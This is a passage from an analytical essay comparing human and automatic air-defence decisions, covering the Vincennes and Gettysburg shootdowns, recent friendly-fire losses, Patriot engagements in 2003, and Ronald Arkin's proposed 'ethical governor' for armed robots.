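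The choice between these explanations affects how much blame belongs to the equipment. The press read Fogarty's findings as clearing Aegis, as the title of Time's *Blaming men not machines* suggests. The radar was accurate. But if the track-number theory is even partly right, the software had given an airliner's old number to another aircraft within minutes, apparently without making sure the captain knew. The IFF equipment had also stayed pointed at an airport while its operator thought he was querying a plane in flight. Fogarty recommended a mode in which the IFF query would follow the selected aircraft, and an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe suggested a label reading "ascending" or "descending", which needs no AI and might have exposed the error to everyone in the room.

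### What an automatic system would have done in 1988

Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data from his computers. This is good evidence for automation because it comes from the Navy's own investigator. His superiors disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the final false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used civil codes and followed airline routes, so doing either did not prove that an aircraft was an airliner.

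An automatic system would have read the height correctly, but its rules would have determined whether it fired. If its programmers had set it to attack any unidentified aircraft that left Bandar Abbas, approached the ship and did not answer, it would still have shot down Flight 655. It might also have fired sooner, because Rogers waited about a minute and a half past his planned firing point of 20 miles, and a program with a fixed limit would not have waited. A rule that required a military code or a descent would have spared the airliner, but it would also have let through an attacking Iranian pilot who climbed gently and used a civil code.

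Machine learning would not have avoided the problem, because the software's answer would have depended on the examples used to train it. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Software trained on those challenges would have had almost no examples of airliners, and might have classified any challenged aircraft as probably military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one nearby control centre in a single week that July. Training on all traffic would have given the software a much higher starting estimate of the chance that an aircraft was an airliner.

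The crew of another ship, USS Sides, did identify the airliner. Its commander, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing and giving off no signals typical of an F-14. He pointed a missile radar at it, which a fighter pilot would probably have noticed, and it didn't react. He concluded that it was not a threat. People could therefore identify the plane correctly with less advanced equipment. But Carlson had an easier task, because nobody was shooting at his ship and the plane was not heading for it.

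Cox reports that Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own. This resembles automation bias, except that Carlson was trusting a machine on another ship. Software that compared the two ships' identifications and sounded an alert when they differed might have prevented the shooting, but only if Carlson had entered his identification.

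Nobody on Vincennes was formally punished. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a private letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. Carlucci maintained that the crew's errors, even taken together, were not decisive (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*).

### The Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and her escorts were in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at ships for more than a year. Gettysburg ran air defence for the group. On the evening of 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired back sooner than the Americans expected. Some of the returning jets received new orders to hunt incoming drones and missiles. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, said this surprised him and that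 he called his superiors to object.

The cruiser's crew then missed some messages and came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. At 11:25 p.m. GMT, by then 22 December in the Red Sea, they mistook an F/A-18 Super Hornet returning to the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired a missile at it. The jet's two crew members watched the launch and at first thought the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and the Navy later rescued them. About a minute after the first launch, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

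The Navy released its findings in December 2025. Several of the systems that should have identified the jets were unreliable. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it sometimes displayed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to match a reply with the right track. The crew had also reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had problems.

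The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators saw them as unknown contacts. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The sailors had little experience working with the carrier, because Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. Her crew had also taken no part in planning that night's attack.

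People outside the cruiser noticed the mistake quickly. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols where the supposed cruise missile had been, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, the crew ignored or didn't hear other calls to stop. An immediate order would have come too late for the first jet's crew, but it might have prevented the second launch if it had reached the right person within about a minute.

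The investigators concluded that, given all the information available to Hodges, the decision to fire was wrong and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed Hodges from command about a month after the shooting. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from worn equipment and inexperienced crews.

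Official descriptions of the cause differ in emphasis. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, presumably meaning that nobody challenged the decision firmly enough. It doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16. On the day of the release, officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. Someone who read only the summary would classify the shootdown as human error, although part of the cause was a machine fault that the crew didn't know about.

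### What an automatic system would have done in 2024

The crew of Vincennes misread or misheard accurate data, but Gettysburg's data were incomplete, so following the computer more closely would not have been enough to prevent the mistake there. An automatic system that treated the lack of a friendly IFF reply as a sign of an enemy would probably have fired at the same two jets the Gettysburg crew did, and might well have fired at the third, which the crew spared.

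An AI system could have done better if its designers had prepared it for faulty equipment. If it had recorded that the IFF was unreliable, and kept that record when the shift changed, it could have treated a missing reply as no evidence and looked for other signs. The investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. A program, or a sailor with a whiteboard, could also have compared the number of jets that had taken off with the number that had landed, which would have contradicted the belief that they were all back.

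But the software would first have to detect the fault. Gettysburg's IFF failed intermittently, partly because of software problems that the Navy had not yet corrected. A self-check written by the same engineers might have missed them too. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and many presumably had the flaw, but only Gettysburg is known to have shot down an American jet in that campaign. The other crews may have used other information to make up for the fault, or it may seldom have mattered. If the crews were making up for it, having those ships fire automatically would have removed that protection.

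One simple remedy would be to make each incoming shift read and sign a list of known faults before taking over. Another would be an interlock that requires a second form of identification whenever the IFF is unreliable, although a crew facing a real cruise missile might not have time to obtain one. The Navy has introduced 15 training measures as well as the software corrections, but it has not published figures showing whether mistaken engagements have become rarer.

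### Friendly fire in 2026

A comparison with machines needs recent evidence of human error, and the American war with Iran has produced new incidents. On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had survived.

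The command did not specify who had fired or with what weapon. Unnamed sources told American newspapers and magazines that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this when Ryan described the reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) notes that in September the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for American lawmakers, still listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire.

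On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and a US drone boat rescued him. Two days later Central Command gave the preliminary cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and said a full investigation was under way. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Iran's military had already blamed a second F-16, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, but the American statement does not name the type of aircraft.

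Together with the Super Hornet, that makes five American fighters lost to American or allied action in just under two years. That is enough to show that people still make such mistakes with modern equipment, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many chances crews had to make them. President Trump crudely linked such losses to the amount of firing when reporters asked him about the F-16, saying, "If you shoot enough, you are going to hit something." The count also leaves out near misses. An unnamed American official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) called them common around Hormuz, where escorting ships means flying close to incoming drones and missiles.

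The five losses may not all belong in a human baseline. A person probably misidentified the F-15Es if a Kuwaiti pilot fired on them, but if a missile battery did, its software may have contributed to the mistake. Central Command also has not explained what led the other aircraft to target the F-16.

Future incidents may also be harder to find in official records. On the day of the F-16 finding, Pentagon chief spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Verbalaitis, 2026, *U.S. Military Reveals Humiliating Twist in F-16 Scare*). His definition covers attacks on American or allied forces by their own side, so it would exclude an airliner shot down by mistake, like Flight 655, even if the crew had made the same error.

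## Automatic firing under supervision: the Patriot batteries of 2003

On Vincennes and Gettysburg, a captain had to decide to fire, but the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries could also launch missiles automatically unless a soldier stopped them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the soldiers believed an enemy missile was coming because their computers showed one. Patriot's software was rule-based, so these losses are only indirect evidence about machine learning.

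### Who must act in each mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van for its crew. The computer keeps a running record of position and speed, called a track, for each object the radar detects. It sends an IFF query and compares the track with programmed criteria. It then labels the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

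Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the next step depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats, but a soldier has to approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer launches at any track that meets its criteria unless a soldier halts it.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| For a missile to leave | A soldier must approve the engagement | Nobody has to act |
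| To prevent a launch | Nobody has to act | A soldier must halt the engagement |
| To stop a missile in flight | A soldier must abort it | A soldier must abort it |
| Position of the person | In the loop | On the loop |

A launcher must also be in "ready" status. One on "standby" cannot fire, even if the computer has chosen a target.

John Hawley, the Army engineering psychologist who doubted people's ability to monitor machines, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. His main complaint about automatic mode was that soldiers could let the computer run an engagement or stop it, but had few other ways to influence its choices.

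Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American 1970s system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where far more aircraft could be mistaken for missiles. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed this policy after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

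The Army's confidence in Patriot rested partly on its record in 1991, when the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80%. Congress's auditors later credited Patriot with no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of a news report.

### The Tornado

In 2003, Patriot batteries were meant to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. They were not supposed to shoot at aircraft, but that restriction protected friendly aircraft only as long as the computer could tell them from missiles.

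The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. At 23:48 GMT on 22 March, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. An IFF query got no response, and the crew launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

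The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on weapons from all over the world. A descending Tornado met the criteria. The British board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the threat from Iraq.

A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the label and the launch. The board concluded that the IFF had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit did not always display. Ground staff had checked it before engine start, the navigator had later checked the switches, and a British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during its mission. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident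 more likely, although a power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

The crew also knew little about nearby air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. A crew with more information might have noticed that the supposed missile was accompanying a friendly jet. McCarthy pointed out in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis that the crew had no second way to identify the aircraft once IFF had failed.

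Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Ministry's figure is probably more reliable, because its board had statements from American witnesses. The extra time matters because the board thought the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. But the Army had taught the crew to engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile.

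The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, but does not state which mode the battery was in. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If that was true of the Tornado, a person approved the computer's mistake. Brookings judged that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss, which is hard to reconcile with a minute's delay and a launch by the crew.

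American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the IFF failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training and the planning of air routes. The firing was therefore mistaken but not unauthorised, and stricter obedience to the rules would not have prevented it.

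### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted crews to check again before firing another missile. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier, past the Iraqi city of Karbala. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their headquarters, where the officer in charge, the tactical director, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and their computers already had a target, so the order allowed them to fire, and they launched two interceptors. White saw the interceptors and tried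 to evade them, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds, his father told reporters.

Standby failed as a safeguard because the director had to remember what the computer would do when standby ended. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. "Ready" had been the launcher's normal condition before the change, but afterwards, ordering it with a target on the screen amounted to an order to fire, although it still sounded like an order to prepare.

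In semi-automatic mode, a soldier would have had to approve the launch itself, which would have given commanders a clearer chance to reconsider. But Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles. A better arrangement might have let the computer do the calculations but required one explicit approval, or displayed a warning that returning a launcher to ready would fire it at once. Either change would have added a few seconds.

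Published accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. According to Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News Clone, the headquarters staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and broke the procedures for bringing the battery to launch status. That suggests someone decided to fire, which would make the loss a mistaken engagement and perhaps also an unauthorised firing. In Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire, so the launch was accidental, although the missile was aimed at a target that the computer had wrongly identified.

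Accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command found that the battery had mistaken the jet for a missile and that headquarters had then labelled the jet's path a missile track, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the jet, but in 2017 he described a false track, caused by electromagnetic interference, where there was no object. In this version, the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and found White's jet nearby instead.

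The difference affects which remedy would have worked. If the computer mislabelled a real jet, better classification or a working IFF exchange might have saved it. A false track returns no IFF reply, and that silence would have seemed to confirm that the track was hostile. Reports of the same missile from two batteries may also have looked like confirmation, although one source of interference could have misled both radars. False tracks were a known problem during the invasion. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit, described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

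An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and there was extremely little time to abort.

### What the Defense Science Board and Hawley found

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. It acknowledged that the missiles were slower than some and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, which made them easier targets in that respect.

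The Arms Control Association reports that Patriot did not engage 14 other Iraqi missiles. Four were reportedly out of range and one exploded soon after launch. Officials gave no reason for the other nine, although at least three may have been heading where they would do no harm. Patriot also shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low and are easier to confuse with aircraft.

The board identified three main weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Encrypted IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, the batteries operated largely automatically, and soldiers were trained to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but not a month in which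 friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

Only the last finding is directly about automation. Bad IFF and poor communications can also mislead people who make every firing decision themselves, as they did on Gettysburg. The board recommended repairing the IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control.

Hawley investigated why the operators had trusted the software so much. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help with what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley found that tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Engineers had not fully corrected the fault, and trainers had not taught crews to expect it. Nobody had tested the planners' assumption that the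 operators would catch the errors.

After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in its crews. An Army inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. Soldiers learned to carry out a procedure quickly and correctly, but this did little to help them when the computer gave them the wrong target. Hawley identified automation bias, as laboratory experiments have, but he mostly blamed the people who designed the system, wrote the procedures and ran the training.

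Hawley had a stake in this explanation. He had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he says an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. But he gave the warning before the events, and the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training or the trust it encouraged.

Mistakes of this kind continued in tests after the war. During a test of new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team saw frequent simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it. The crews were badly trained, so it is hard to separate the software's faults from theirs. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He did not publish the number of trials, so his reports do not show how common the errors were.

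### One error in five, or one in a million

The error rate depends heavily on what the two losses are divided by. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which is a failure rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate per sortie was one in 20,500. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, and if each had observed every sortie once, there would have been almost 2.5 million observations, or about one error per 1.2 million. This last estimate is a rough guess, since no unit saw every flight and a unit could see the same aircraft more than once, but the board also thought the number of possible observations was in the millions.

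The three figures are useful to different people. A pilot planning a flight would care most about the rate per sortie, while an engineer checking how well the software recognises friendly aircraft needs the rate per observation. A soldier whose computer recommends firing needs to know how often its recommendations are wrong, and the 18% figure comes closest to that.

Software can be very accurate about individual aircraft and still give mostly false alarms. In 2003 there were about 4,000 friendly aircraft sorties for each enemy missile, according to the board. If the software recognised every enemy missile and mistook only 0.1% of friendly aircraft for missiles, it would flag four friendly aircraft for every real missile, and four out of five alarms would be false. For nine out of ten alarms to be genuine, it could mistake only about one friendly aircraft in 36,000 for a missile.

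In a mass attack with as many enemy missiles as friendly aircraft, only about one in a thousand of the same software's alarms would be false. A test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft could therefore make the software look ready for a war in which most of its alarms would be false.

In 2003, Patriot made two wrong engagements and nine right ones, a much better record than in the 0.1% example. But this record includes only errors that ended in a launch. Riggs's report suggests that crews saw other false tracks and didn't fire at them, and nobody has published how many. Two losses are also too few to give a precise rate, since by the usual statistical method they are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 losses in a similar campaign.

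These figures cannot be compared with a human error rate, because no comparable Patriot force fought the same campaign with people making every decision. People also made mistakes in that war. On 24 March an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had targeted his jet, fired at a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. One such error is not enough to estimate a human error rate.

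### The case for automatic fire

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) criticise how the Army used automation but argue strongly that modern air defence is too demanding to do without it. Ballistic missiles approach so fast, and intercepting them takes so many calculations, that people cannot run the whole process by hand. In both wars with Iraq, crews engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode while operators monitored the computer.

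This argument is stronger when many missiles arrive together, because a crew approving each launch could fall behind and let some through. Hawley accepts that automatic fire is necessary in such an attack, and warns that operators who distrust the machine too much can also cause deaths. A single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in 1991, so if even one of the nine missiles in 2003 would have hit a crowded barracks, Patriot probably saved more people than its errors killed.

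Critics can reply that the Army used a mode designed for mass attacks in a war that had none. Iraq's nine missiles averaged about one every three days, while friendly aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties a day. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had a minute, enough for another check if they had had someone to ask. The nine interceptions do not justify that launch, because stopping ballistic missiles did not require firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile.

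Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles works only if the computer identifies them correctly. The batteries involved in White's death were already in such a mode, according to Hawley, but it did not protect him because the computer had reported a ballistic missile. Commanders could instead use automatic mode only when they expect a mass attack and have kept friendly aircraft away, although an enemy might attack without warning.

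Tighter human control also had a drawback. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought there was often too little time to get this approval for a shot at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot crews fired no more interceptors, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

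Some other remedies would not have slowed the crews. The British board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. Safe corridors would reduce the number of aircraft that a battery could mistake for missiles, whatever the software's error rate. Testing each aircraft's IFF after take-off would catch some failures before the aircraft approached a battery. Neither measure requires AI or a choice between human and automatic control.

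Better software could also help, and developers had already considered using AI to reduce misclassification. Hawley objected that they kept looking for technical solutions while the computer and its crew together remained unreliable. Even a more accurate program would need a very low error rate to be trustworthy among thousands of friendly aircraft. Operators might also check the program less if it were usually right.

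Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, doubt that such supervision gives people much control. They studied 28 air-defence systems and argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They say a supervisor must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions. The Army had not taught them about the known faults, had not yet delivered their communications equipment, and had trained them to trust the computer. Bode and Watts support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but their conditions would also help an armed force that opposed one.

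### The Army and the Navy

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both leave identification to people or automate it, and both can fire by themselves while a person watches. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services used them very differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default, gave its crews routine drills and encouraged them to trust the computer. On Aegis ships, several trained sailors helped to identify each contact, even in an automatic setting, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system might be malfunctioning.

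The equipment alone cannot explain these differences, which supports the claim that an organisation's habits help determine how people use a machine. An armed force could get worse results from software that worked well in another country because it trained its crews less or rotated them too often. A setting meant for emergencies may also become routine. Patriot's automatic mode went from something crews were told to avoid to the default in under twenty years.

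But the comparison does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. A Navy crew on an Aegis ship killed 290 people when it shot down Flight 655, while Patriot batteries killed three airmen in 2003. Those totals don't show that the Army's approach is safer either, because an airliner carries far more people than a fighter, and nobody has published comparable exposure figures for the two services. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry a risk of accidents.

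The Navy's caution about IFF had limits too. Under the same manual, crews who received no correct reply were to have as many aircraft as possible investigate the contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short.

Kahn and colleagues also overstate the contrast between human and machine. They write that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but the crew had to make that judgment themselves.

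After the war the Army tested a new command centre at battalion headquarters, modelled on the control room of the Navy's Aegis cruisers, that would take over firing decisions from the crews in the vans. Hawley thought this could give the people making those decisions a better view of the surrounding air traffic, but only if they could still act in time. Some of the errors that led to White's death, though, were made at headquarters, where the staff accepted the false report and a director gave an order without realising what it would do.

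## Could machines commit fewer war crimes? Ronald Arkin's proposal

The Patriot crews killed their allies by mistake. But some soldiers deliberately kill people unlawfully, for example by shooting prisoners or attacking a village after losing a friend. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has proposed that armed robots could partly remedy such crimes. The robots would carry an "ethical governor", a program that blocks unlawful shots. The US Army helped fund the research.

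### Four premises

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, does not expect robots to be perfect, but he is convinced that "they can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". His argument depends on four premises:

1. Soldiers commit crimes partly because of fear, anger, revenge, frustration and pressure from the people around them.
2. Engineers can build a machine that has none of these.
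3. A machine does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
4. Engineers will eventually build machines that recognise lawful targets and apply the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do.

If all four are true, machines could in time break the laws of war less often than people. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes.

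The third premise is probably the most original. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching man has a gun may die if the man is armed, while a commander can accept the loss of a robot. But this advantage is smaller when the robot is guarding people. If it is escorting a patrol, holding fire puts the patrol at risk, and the robot's programmers have to decide how much risk to accept on the soldiers' behalf.

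A machine would also lack some feelings that prevent killing. Arkin cites US Army interviews from the Second World War in which only 15% of the men had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figures. If many soldiers are reluctant to kill, that reluctance presumably protects some civilians too, and a machine's rules would have to provide the same restraint.

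The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. Arkin calls his work "very preliminary" and lists distinguishing fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain.

### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

Arkin supports the first premise with a US Army survey. Between August and October 2006, a mental health team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. For the first time, the team included questions about battlefield ethics. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

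The Army repeated the survey in 2007 and found little change, so a general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his troops. Unit leaders showed clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed them with their soldiers for 60 to 90 minutes. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, compared answers from one brigade before and after the training:

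| Soldiers' answers | All units, 2006 | One brigade, before training | Same brigade, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 42% | 64% |

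When the Army presented the 2006 results, its acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had bad thoughts about non-combatants did not act on them. But her own figures showed that about 10% of those surveyed had admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property, according to *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007).

These answers partly support Arkin's first premise. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants, and those who had lost a team member reported more violations. But none of the questions about soldiers' own conduct covered shooting someone unlawfully. The closest was whether their unit ignored the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire. Several soldiers could have reported the same incident, and breaking those rules is not always a crime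 because they can be stricter than the law.

The surveys cannot supply a human baseline for unlawful firing. The US Army Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), which reports the 2007 survey, acknowledges that nobody had validated the ethics questions. Local medical staff and officers chose who took part, mostly from front-line units, so the results did not represent all 138,000 American soldiers then in Iraq. The 2006 survey used almost the same method. Some soldiers probably also hid what they had done, even on an anonymous form.

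They also leave some doubt about the role of emotion. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder were much more likely to report mistreating non-combatants or their property, but this link disappeared once Warner and colleagues accounted for how much combat the soldiers had seen. Combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. It may well lead to misconduct through rage and grief, as Arkin would expect, but it also gives soldiers more contact with civilians and more chances to mistreat them.

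The training results complicate Arkin's argument. Reports of unnecessary property damage fell by almost two-thirds, even though the soldiers surveyed afterwards had seen more combat. The study had no control group, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. The drop in hitting and kicking was also small enough to be due to chance. Still, if about an hour of discussion can change how soldiers behave, a fair test would compare robots with well-trained soldiers. Training also costs far less than a new weapon.

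### How the ethical governor works

The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the software proposes a shot, the governor allows or blocks it. Arkin took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

Each rule in the governor has a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, an on/off setting and a logical formula. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property has the formula "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark", and it applies when both parts are true. An obligation is a mission order that requires an attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

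The governor keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory, which the design allows people to change only with a special two-key permission. A separate short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Before any shot, someone must have authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into statements that are true or false, such as "target is near a medical facility".
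2. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level before the mission.
3. It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the shot.
4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, it also blocks the shot.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and buildings, and looks for a weapon and a release point that keep this harm within a set limit. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.
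6. If it blocks a shot, it informs the operator and the robot's planning software which rule was responsible.

In logical notation, the robot may fire only if

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

D means that the robot has identified the target, the Fs are prohibitions, the Os are obligations, and P means that the expected harm is within the limit. ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The governor therefore holds fire by default, and it blocks even a lawful shot if no order requires it.

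Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack. The convoy is in an area where the drone may fire, no prohibition rules out the attack outright, and the order to engage convoys applies. But the team rated the target's military importance at only 2 out of 5, which permits no more than low damage to civilians and their property.

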